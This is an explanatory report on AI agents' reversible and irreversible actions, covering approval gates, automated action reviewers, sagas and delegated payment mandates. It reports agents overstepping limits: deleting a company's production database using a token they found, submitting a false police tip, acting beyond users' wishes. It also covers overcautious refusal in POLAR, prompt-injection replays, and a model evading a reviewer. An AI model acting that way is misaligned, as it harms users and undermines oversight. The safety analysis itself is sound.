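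MCP's own labels let a tool's maker mark it as read-only, destructive or open to the outside world. The protocol's specification warns that these labels are only as trustworthy as whoever supplied them. Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their own classes and compared the results with the registry for the 481 tools where a comparison was possible. The translated labels differed from the registry for 118 tools, about a quarter, and were stricter for 85 of these and more lenient for 33.

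Some of the disagreement was inevitable because no combination of MCP labels translates to R2. A deployer who relies on those labels therefore cannot tell an action with a refund from one without. Other differences would change what an agent may do unsupervised. If a deployer required approval from R2 upwards, 20 tools would need approval under the registry but not under the MCP labels. Ten of those are labelled read-only in MCP but irreversible in the registry. The reverse is true of 41 other tools, which would need approval only under the MCP labels.

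It is hard to know which side is right because the registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI help. Sufi was the only person who checked them, reviewing 150 tools and rating 148. Of those ratings, 139 were AI suggestions that Sufi approved in batches. Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft labels, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

The mismatches were uneven. Sufi agreed with 30 of the 34 R4 labels in the sample but only one of the 31 R1 labels, and moved the other 30 up the scale. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have noticed the change and who would have to handle the recovery. Sufi was reviewing AI suggestions about a registry he helped to write, so his approval is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, and the paper does not claim otherwise. The results do suggest that the R1 label, "restorable", is the one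 to distrust. This matters because the suggested policy lets an agent make R1 changes first and report them afterwards.

### What happened when researchers tried to undo things

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the recovery methods that the ratings depend on. In the file experiments, an agent edited a text file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried to remove the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file always brought back the original text, but it also erased any work the colleague had done. A more careful method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, so it left the agent's mistake in place whenever the colleague had edited the file. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, could remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's if they were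 in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, a person had to decide what to keep.

Git, a version-control system, saves each set of changes as a commit. The registry rates committing as R1 because a command called a soft reset can undo it. The reset worked for ordinary commits, but when the commit came in the middle of merging two lines of work, the reset restored the files and lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, the reset undid the colleague's commit instead of the agent's.

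The database tests used SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. Deleting a table that the agent had created usually undid the creation. But if someone had since added a row, deleting the table also deleted that row. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared only the two states would have counted this as a success. For ordinary updates, the database's rollback command did nothing, because the tool had made the change final before returning its answer. The researchers could reverse an update if they had saved the old values first. A condition in the reverse update kept it from overwriting a later change to the same row.

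Whether closing a browser tab lost unsaved work depended on the browser and on how someone else had built the web page, even though the agent's tool call was the same each time. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. An unsaved draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. A page that saved every keystroke locally recovered the full draft in all three.

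Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims, using a handful of invented files and databases, so the results show how recovery can fail but not how often. Later edits always came one at a time. Recovery would presumably be harder if two people and an agent were writing at the same moment, but that remains untested.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

To see how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi used recordings of earlier agent runs to determine where their rules would have required a pause for approval. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and τ²-bench, which covers customer-service tasks. Of the 2,158 runs, 949 contained malicious instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of those, and the researchers could link the success to a particular action in 29.

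Pausing only for severe actions would have stopped 9 of the 29, and pausing before anything that changes data would have stopped 18. The full system, which paused at R2 and above, stopped all 29. It includes a "session guard" that treats any outgoing call as R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

The perfect score is weaker evidence for the five classes than it seems, because all 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. When the researchers treated such visits as ordinary reading, the system stopped 18 attacks, the same as the simple rule. The number of pauses in the 1,209 runs without an attack was also nearly the same, at 1,891 against 1,895, and rose to 1,904 when web visits counted as possible leaks. The gain therefore came from recognizing that some reading also sends information out, and the finer scale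 otherwise added almost nothing for this purpose to a plain distinction between reading and writing.

Of 770 attack-free runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause, so the rules would have interrupted about 85% of these runs. Saving copies of files so that edits could be undone removed only one pause from the attack-free runs. Waghmare and Sufi had hoped to reduce the number of approvals, but report that they did not.

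All the recordings came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is several generations old, and newer models may fall for different attacks. The benchmark tools differed from those in the registry, so the researchers had to classify 106 more by judgement. The recordings also can't show what a person would have decided at each pause, or what the agent would have done next. The study measures where the rules would have stopped an agent, but not whether stopping there would have prevented harm.

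### Why crossing an organisational boundary matters

Suppose the procurement agent in the server purchase orders 40 servers when its principal wanted four. While the order is still a draft in the buyer's own system, anyone there can delete it. The buyer can restore the earlier state from its records, and nobody else has seen the order.

Once the seller receives the order, the buyer can still correct its own records, but the sale is now in the seller's records too. The buyer needs the seller's consent to cancel, unless the contract lets it cancel for a fixed fee. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, a restorable action has become hard to recover, or at best compensable, even though the agent may only have sent the order.

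Once the order is placed, it becomes harder to reverse even if the buyer's agent does nothing more. The seller ships the servers, books a freight company and hires installers. A refund would return the buyer's money, but it would not compensate the installers for their lost week, and the buyer may have no contract with them or even know they exist. Reversing the order now means compensating companies outside the original deal. When the seller also uses agents, these commitments may follow the order within seconds, whereas a human order clerk would often have taken long enough for the buyer to call and cancel.

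Disclosing information is even harder to reverse. The seller has learned from the order how much capacity the buyer is planning, and perhaps what it is willing to pay. The seller can agree to delete the order, but it can't unlearn what it read, and its agent may have stored the details in memory or passed them to a supplier. The same leak within one company would matter much less, because everyone who saw the details would work for the same employer.

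Reid and colleagues describe the general pattern as a loss of unilateral reach, meaning that one party can no longer undo the action alone. A marketplace could restore some reversibility, for instance by holding each order for an hour before the seller's agent may act on it, but the buyer can't impose that delay alone.

The classes become less informative when an agent sends content to outsiders. Any such delivery is R4, which would seem to put a request for a price list in the same class as a letter revealing the buyer's highest price, since nobody can recall either one. A company that required approval for every R4 action would have to approve almost everything its procurement agent wrote to a supplier.

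A boundary can sometimes make recovery easier. PocketOS got its data back because a different company, Railway, had kept a copy out of the agent's reach and had good reason to help a customer. A seller who has just sold 40 servers at a good price has less reason to help undo the mistake, and a stranger on the open internet may have no reason to help at all.

### The false police tip

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks it had generated for randomly selected web pages, one of which belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July 2026, the model submitted a false tip through the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

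The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. It describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal and states that Anthropic notified each government agency involved.

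Anthropic could stop the test, but it had no authority over the police department's records. If the tip had reached a detective, an apology could have explained it but not recovered the time spent on it. The recipient's spam filter kept the consequences small, but no one at Anthropic had chosen that filter or could have counted on it.

The delay before someone notices a mistake matters as much as the boundary. The notice to the police came 81 days after the submission, while Crane wrote publicly about the PocketOS deletion the day after it happened. A 48-hour undo window would have helped Crane but would have expired long before anyone acted on the tip, because recovery can't begin until someone notices the mistake. A deployer relying on an undo function therefore has to compare the length of the window with the time it usually takes to spot a mistake.

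### Permanent is not the same as serious

The less reversible of the two incidents did less harm, contrary to what the word "irreversible" suggests. Nobody could take back the false tip, but it did very little harm. Railway restored the PocketOS database, apparently in full, but only after serious harm. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports more than 30 hours of disruption, during which some of PocketOS's customers effectively couldn't operate. Restoring the data did not undo that disruption, so the same request caused a reversible data loss and, in that sense, an irreversible outage.

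Waghmare and Sufi also distinguish reversibility from severity, and warn against using their classes in place of a judgement about severity. But their own scale partly mixes the two. It puts every change to access rights or service availability in R3, however easy the change is to reverse. If an administrator locks the night shift out of a hospital's records system, they can usually restore access with a few clicks. The reason to ask before locking staff out is that a patient could be harmed in the meantime, which is a matter of severity. They list this overlap among the paper's limitations.

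A deployer could assess severity and reversibility separately for each tool, asking how bad the result could be before anyone corrects it and whether anyone could correct it at all. A thank-you note to a supplier is permanent but harmless, so it needs no approval. Suspending a customer's account may take one click to reverse, but the customer can still lose a day's trade. The replay gives some reason to ask both questions, since the rule based on severity alone missed 20 of the 29 attacks, while the rules based on reversibility interrupted most of the ordinary work.

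## Approval, delay and rollback

A deployer can stop an agent's action before it happens, delay its effect, or try to reverse it afterwards. Acting early is usually easier, because a buyer can decline to place an order without asking anyone but may need the seller's help to cancel one. But an early check relies on less information, since many mistakes only become obvious later.

### Spending caps

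The simplest control is a spending cap. The harness compares each proposed payment with a fixed limit, then approves it, refuses it or refers it to a person. The check requires no judgement, so it is fast and a seller's persuasion can't change the result.

A spending cap fails when the amount on a request is less than the total the company will spend. Under a limit of $10,000 per order, an agent can buy $12,000 of servers in two orders of $6,000. It can also sign up for a $500 monthly service with a three-year minimum term, which commits the company to $18,000, because the first payment is only $500. A limit on total spending catches split orders if all the sub-agents' spending counts toward the same total. A cap also doesn't prevent an agent from buying the wrong servers, and it doesn't work properly if the limit is wrong, as the outdated limit in the server purchase was.

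### Approval gates and habit

An approval gate holds an action until someone permits it. In a coding agent, the gate is usually a prompt that displays a command for the user to accept or reject. A purchasing gate might display the supplier, the price and the delivery date. The reviewer can judge only what is on the screen, so a manager who sees a familiar supplier and a reasonable price cannot tell that the agent chose the wrong model of server.

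The main objection to these gates is that people approve almost everything out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are presumably harmless and a careful reviewer would accept them too. The article's stronger evidence is an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

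The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. But they knew someone was assessing them, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic used the results to justify making automated review the default, so it had an interest in humans scoring poorly.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off Claude Code's permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

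### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Whether people could manage with fewer gates depends on how often agents take actions that need one. The best available figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other organisations use to run agents on Claude models. Claude itself classified each call from its context.

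About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8%, or roughly 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The headline figures don't include how many of those 8,000 had a person involved.

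Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

Data from Claude Code also support the point about experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in. That is plausible, but the product required approval by default at the time, so some users may have just changed a setting they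 disliked. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work that needs more correction.

The study has several limits:

- It covers one provider, from late 2025 to early 2026.
- Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and the sampling method gives extra weight to tasks with many steps.
- Anthropic could not link the API calls into complete runs, or always tell real work from tests.
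- In manual checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats those figures as upper bounds. Review that takes place later in a customer's own systems would not show up at all.

Anthropic plans to extend the analysis. Its August article has newer figures for Claude Code but does not update the sample of API calls.

### How often a person would have to decide

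Because agents make many calls, even a 0.8% rate can make an irreversible action likely over a long run. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call in a run of 100 would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. In a run of 500, it would be about 98%.

The calls aren't independent, because the rate of irreversible calls depends on the job. An agent that answers customers may send an email in every run, while one that tidies up code may never do anything irreversible. Suppose every run has 100 calls and all the irreversible ones fall in one run out of 20. Those runs would contain 16 each, and only 5% of runs would have any, compared with 55% if the calls were independent. Irreversible calls probably also cluster within a run, since an order, a payment and a confirmation tend to come at the end. An agent that has misread the order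 quantity will repeat the mistake in all three.

Irreversible calls average 0.8 per 100, whether or not they occur independently. Asking a person to approve only those calls would therefore produce less than one question per 100 calls overall. A coding team might hardly notice, but a customer-service team could get so many questions that people start approving them out of habit again. When irreversible calls are clustered, fewer questions are needed, because one question before an order can also cover the payment and confirmation.

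This only works if the harness can identify an irreversible call before it runs. Claude classified the calls afterwards and could see the conversation, but a gate has to rely on labels that are often wrong. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs under rules of this kind, the rules interrupted most of the successful runs.

### Would fewer gates help?

There is some evidence that people pay more attention to approval requests that matter. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions.

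The experiment with the testers also suggests that cutting the number of approval prompts would not be enough. Even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. If that holds elsewhere, fewer prompts might raise a reviewer's catch rate only from 5% to 17%. A better gate would also have to show the reviewer what the action changes and whether anyone can undo it.

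*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared a chat interface with one that shows what the agent has changed and labels each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. The 37 participants felt more in control of recovery with the second interface and trusted the agent more. Both interfaces replayed the same execution, so the agent's performance can't explain the extra trust, which could make reviewers less careful.

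Having fewer gates also leaves time to check each request properly. A manager who approves 300 purchases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, but one who approves ten has 48 minutes, enough to call the supplier. On balance, the case for fewer gates seems good, mainly because of this extra time. Neither the plan rejections nor the experiment measures how well people judge a rare, clearly presented request, so how much they would catch is still unknown.

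### Automated reviewers

Several coding tools now send most of these decisions to a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action by explaining it, and hidden instructions on a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower check that writes out its reasoning re-examines whatever the filter flags. If the reviewer refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

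This reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the vendor had shown to the testers. The testers rejected only six of the commands it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%).

The reviewer did worse in an earlier test on real incidents. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine. The fast filter alone missed 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4% for the full system. Anthropic in effect accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

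*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's Codex. In its illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no approval. The other 720 would otherwise have needed a person's approval. The automatic reviewer approves 713 of them and refuses seven. After those refusals, the agent finds a safer route in four cases and asks the user in three. In tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system doesn't guarantee security, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request. According to OpenAI's documentation, the feature changes who reviews a request but gives the agent no new permissions.

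The reviewer in Cursor, another coding tool, can open files before deciding whether to block an action, because a command to run a script reveals little about what the script does. It therefore has more evidence than Anthropic's reviewer, but it is also exposed to whatever the files contain. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

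When an agent delegates a task to a sub-agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a reviewer checking the sub-agent would treat everything in that instruction as authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the reviewer when the agent hands over the task and again when the result comes back. A company can do this for its own sub-agents, but it can't review the steps of a price-comparison agent that another company runs.

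These figures all come from companies that sell the tools, and they cover only coding. Anthropic lets an agent edit project files without review because version control can restore them. Purchasing has no equivalent way to undo an action, so a person overseeing a procurement agent would have to review a larger share of its actions and would probably interrupt it more often.

### Clearance periods

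A clearance period is a delay between a decision and its effect. An approved order waits in a queue and goes out at a set time unless someone cancels it. If nobody responds, an approval gate blocks the action, whereas a clearance period lets it through. Clearance therefore suits actions that are usually right and whose errors staff would quickly recognise. A buyer could release the day's agent orders at six in the evening. Someone scanning the list would see two $6,000 server orders next to each other, even if each was under the cap for a single order.

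*Cordon* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the system holds back effects on the outside world until it has checked the whole transaction. The check uses the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy as they stand at that moment. In the server purchase, a check at release would have applied the corrected limit of $10,000. Once an effect is released, the system can no longer take it back, so *Cordon* leaves it to audit or compensation.

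A clearance period is useful only if someone reads the queue, and like an undo window, it must last longer than people take to notice a mistake. Waiting can also lose the buyer a deal, since a quote may expire or another buyer may take the last of the stock. Delays add up along a chain of agents. If four agents in turn each hold a request for an hour, a simple purchase takes half a working day. The hold must also come before the seller's agent can see the order, because the seller will still have whatever information it learned from the order. There seems to be little measured evidence on how long a clearance period should be.

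### Sagas

The ideal remedy for an action that has taken effect is to restore what it changed. A database can cancel a half-finished transaction by putting back every original value. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) explains that this is possible because the database owns all the data involved. No party to a purchase owns all the data involved, so none can reverse the purchase this way.

The alternative is the saga, a database technique that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987 and that Zhai and colleagues' classes draw on. Each step in a saga has a compensating step. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for those already completed, starting with the most recent. For example, if it booked a flight and a hotel but then failed to book a train, it would cancel the hotel and then the flight. The software needs only a log of the completed steps and the compensating step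 for each.

*AtomicFaaS* notes that other systems can see and act on each step until the compensation runs. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. For example, an agent may have permission to book a hotel but not to cancel the booking. When several agents work at the same time, undoing one agent's steps may require coordination with the others, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026).

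### SagaLLM, STRATUS and POLAR

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga to teams of language-model agents. The system records what each agent did, why, and which later steps depend on it, in a log kept outside the models. Separate agents check the results, and a failed check triggers the compensations. In the paper's travel example, the compensation for each of five bookings is a cancellation under the supplier's own terms.

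The tests provide little evidence about compensation, because Chang and Geng used four planning problems, such as getting friends to a wedding after a traffic accident, and no agent booked or cancelled anything. Claude 3.7 failed to update a driving time, and DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to an airport he had already reached. An outside log should reduce such errors, but the paper describes its results case by case, without success rates. It also states that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, although it calls the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM depends on model prompts for some of its operations, so hallucination could affect the recovery.

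STRATUS, by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), repairs faults in cloud services. As Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe in *POLAR*, the system groups repairs into short transactions and keeps a stack of its actions. Whether a transaction stands depends on a measure of severity, and if it doesn't stand, an undo agent reverses its actions. Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two benchmark suites.

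This is better evidence than SagaLLM's, but it comes from an environment that one organisation controls, where undoing a change needs nobody's consent. Cloud repair also remains hard. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 65% on 20 tasks, and common failures included repairs that didn't last and actions the agent wasn't permitted to take. The best score in *SRE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents under a continuous stream of faults, was 41.3 out of 100.

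POLAR looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. A person first lists, for each tool, which other tool reverses it and how completely. POLAR then builds a possible undo sequence and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a compensation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any action whose undo sequence scores below 0.80.

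Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones scored lower. On retail tasks, five of the six did worse. POLAR often refused returns and exchanges there that the customers may well have wanted.

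Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for a way to undo actions. In a follow-up test on one model, a version that refused almost every change gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Kang and colleagues accept that their results don't show a benefit beyond cautious refusal, and that task scores don't measure prevented harm. When a customer wants something that nobody can undo, asking them to confirm it is arguably better than refusing. POLAR has a confirmation mode, but the records for it were too incomplete for a comparison.

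### When the agent doesn't know what happened

A saga depends on an accurate record of which steps succeeded. If a payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, an agent that tries again may charge the buyer twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 business tasks, running each with and without a lost confirmation. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Where they had succeeded normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials.

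The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request, so the receiving system can recognise and ignore the repeat. In the three tasks where the receiving system supported keys, two of them payments, agents that could complete the task under normal conditions always recovered. In five tasks without protection, retrying duplicated the action every time. Over all 12 tasks, the advantage of keys was not statistically clear, because most of the receiving systems ignored them.

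The main tests used two small Llama models, although Sah and colleagues found the same gap with commercial ones. A stronger model would be more likely to check before retrying, but it can do so only if the seller lets it look up the order. Like cancellation, this depends on the seller, so a buyer has reason to ask about it before letting an agent place orders.

Rolling back the agent itself can also lead to a second payment, and it can restore an authority that should have lapsed, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026). If the buyer restored its procurement agent to the start of the negotiation, the agent might regain its old $20,000 limit. The survey also finds that researchers often propose rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well agents recover.

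### Unwinding the server purchase

Suppose the procurement agent paid $14,000 for the servers, $4,000 above the corrected limit, and then booked an installer. With some invented but ordinary terms, the compensations would look like this:

| Step | Compensating action | Cost to the buyer | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside $14,000 in the budget | Release the money | None | Nobody's |
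| Place the order | Cancel, or return the servers after delivery | Nothing before shipping; afterwards a 15% restocking fee ($2,100) and $300 for freight | The seller's |
| Pay | Refund | A few days without the money | The seller's and the payment provider's |
| Book the installer | Cancel the visit | $500 at short notice | The installer's |
| Send the installer a floor plan | Ask for its deletion | No way to recover what the installer has read | The installer's |

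A saga would undo the steps in the table from the bottom up. Reversing the purchase costs almost nothing if someone notices the mistake before the servers ship and the installer's notice period begins, but it costs $2,900 after delivery, so even a one-day clearance period could be worth having.

At that point, whether the buyer should unwind the purchase depends on the price of equivalent servers. If they are available for $10,000, returning the original servers and buying the others costs $12,900 in total, which saves $1,100. If the cheapest alternative costs more than $11,100, the buyer is better off keeping what it has or asking the seller for a discount. A saga that runs automatically would return the servers in either case, so someone at the buying company should approve the compensation as well as the purchase.

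## Showing who authorised an agent, and for what

When an agent offers to pay, the seller can't see the buyer's internal approvals, so it has to decide whether the agent acts for the company it names and whether that company has allowed this purchase. In most proposals, the agent carries a mandate, a record of what a principal has authorised it to do, which the seller can check. The issuer adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. If someone changes the limit in a signed mandate from $10,000 to $100,000, the signature check fails.

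### How authority travels

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build on two standards that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to another, for example so that a calendar app can read an airline booking. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the user is. For an agent, the process would work like this:

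1. The user signs in with an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token (a small signed file) identifying the user.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. A second token identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limits.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the first two. It sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has revoked it.
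4. The agent presents the tokens to a shop or to another agent.
5. The recipient checks the signatures, the expiry time and the revocation status, and whether the request falls within the agent's powers.
6. The authority ends when the token expires, or earlier if the user revokes it.

In a company, the user would be an employee with an account in the company's own identity system. The seller then also has to trust the company to let only the right employees sign.

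Many users skip these steps and give the agent their own password or a permanent access key. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that such a key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program holding it can use it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a token with permissions over the whole account. The post recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. Tying a token to a secret key that only the intended agent holds also makes a stolen copy much less useful.

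South and colleagues propose writing the limits as structured rules that ordinary software can enforce, because a model may misinterpret a phrase such as "sensitive data". A model could draft the rules from a plain-English instruction for the user to approve. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss translation errors and that attackers could manipulate the translating model. They leave open how reliable the translation is, which matters because a signature protects a rule even if it is wrong.

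### Narrowing along a chain

When an agent delegates, the sub-agent's authority must not exceed its delegator's. If G₁ to Gₙ are the grants along a chain, the authority at the end is their intersection:

authority = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ.

In practice, this means the lowest spending limit, the earliest expiry time and only the goods that every grant allows. For example:

| Grant | Limit | Goods | Expires |
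|---|---|---|---|
| Company to procurement agent | $10,000 | Servers, network equipment | Friday 18:00 |
| Procurement agent to negotiating agent | $8,000 | Servers | Thursday 12:00 |
| Negotiating agent to payment agent | $9,000 | Servers, installation | Friday 12:00 |
| What the payment agent may actually do | $8,000 | Servers | Thursday 12:00 |

The negotiating agent tried to pass on more authority than it had, so the excess has no effect. But a seller who saw only the third grant would accept a $9,000 order on Friday morning. The seller therefore needs to see either the whole chain or a token whose powers each delegation can restrict further but can't expand. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems that use such tokens.

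The intersection rule limits each agent but not their combined spending. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, letting each buy one. Neither exceeds its own limit, yet together they can buy two. The remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the budget before it buys. If the budget is $10,000 and one agent reserves $6,000, a second $6,000 order fails because only $4,000 is left. Checking the balance and reserving the money must be a single step, or both agents could read a balance of $10,000 at the same moment.

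If the first agent's payment times out, the $6,000 should stay reserved until the seller confirms what happened. An idempotency key can stop a repeated request from going through twice, but Zhou and Zhang point out that the key no longer matches if the agent changes the order, splits it or switches to another tool.

Revoking a grant should also end the grants that depend on it. This is complicated when several agents share a sub-agent. One system in the survey, VERA, lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority remains valid. Revocation can't cancel an order that the seller has already received.

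### The purchase above the limit

Suppose that in the server purchase, again at a price of $14,000, the agent read its $20,000 limit on Monday, the company cut it to $10,000 at noon on Wednesday, and the agent accepted the deal at 15:00 on Thursday without checking again. The agent's test was

$14,000 ≤ $20,000,

which is true. The test that mattered on Thursday was

$14,000 ≤ $10,000,

which is false by $4,000. The deal would have failed if the harness had read the current limit from the company's access-management system immediately before sending the acceptance. The harness should do this itself, without leaving it to the model to remember. It should also prevent the limit from changing between the check and the acceptance, or the same mistake could happen on a smaller scale.

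A signed mandate would not have been enough. If the company had signed a week-long mandate for $20,000 on Monday, its signature and expiry date would still have been valid on Thursday. The seller would have found the problem only by checking whether the buyer had revoked the mandate. If mandates had lasted 24 hours, the last one with the old limit would have expired by noon on Thursday, three hours before the deal. An outdated limit can therefore remain in use for no longer than the mandate's lifetime. With very short lifetimes, however, agents must keep requesting new mandates and can't trade if the identity system is down.

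Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for confirmation before committing, and that both agents first issue a structured statement of the terms. The statement alone would not have stopped this deal, because both agents agreed that the price was $14,000. A person or software would still have had to compare that price with the corrected limit.

In a dispute, the old mandate would probably help the seller, who could produce a valid signature for $20,000, whereas the correction existed only in the buyer's system. South and colleagues note that, under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by powers that an agent reasonably appeared to have. A buyer that uses mandates therefore needs to publish its revocations where sellers will look for them.

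### Identifying the agent

A mandate has to refer to a particular agent, but the same model may be running for thousands of customers at once. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore propose identifying each instance, meaning one agent set up for one user with its own history, memory and tools. In their proposal, identity binding links the instance to a person or company, certification supports claims about it (such as how much human oversight it has), and an agent ID collects this information under a unique identifier.

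An agent ID could help with delegation by connecting an agent's activity across several sellers and linking sub-agents to the agent that created them. Existing logins can't do this because an OAuth token works with only one service. But an ID is only useful if other parties recognise it, so the first companies to adopt one gain little.

A certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. In 2009, Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its certification were less trustworthy than sites without it. Certificates for agents could fail in the same way, since unreliable operators have the most to gain from them. An agent's behaviour is also harder to verify than a privacy policy.

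### NIST's concept paper

The US government is still deciding what guidance to give. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation, and how to tie an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions. They are considering standards including OAuth, OpenID Connect, MCP and SPIFFE, which gives running programs their own cryptographic identities.

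They also ask how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can predict everything it will do. Zhou and Zhang's partial answer is to choose the plan with permissions in mind. Suppose an agent can write a report either by processing records locally or by sending them to an outside service, and both would be good enough. It should first look for a plan that fits its existing permissions, and ask for more only if there isn't one.

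The project would start with agents inside organisations, where the organisation has more control. Booth and colleagues explicitly leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so the first guidance would not cover a seller receiving an order from an unknown buyer's agent.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session, reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper and still refers to the work as a planned project. NCCoE links to a summary of the comments in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invites more on a rolling basis. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.) The project is separate from NIST's wider work on agent standards.

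### Payment mandates

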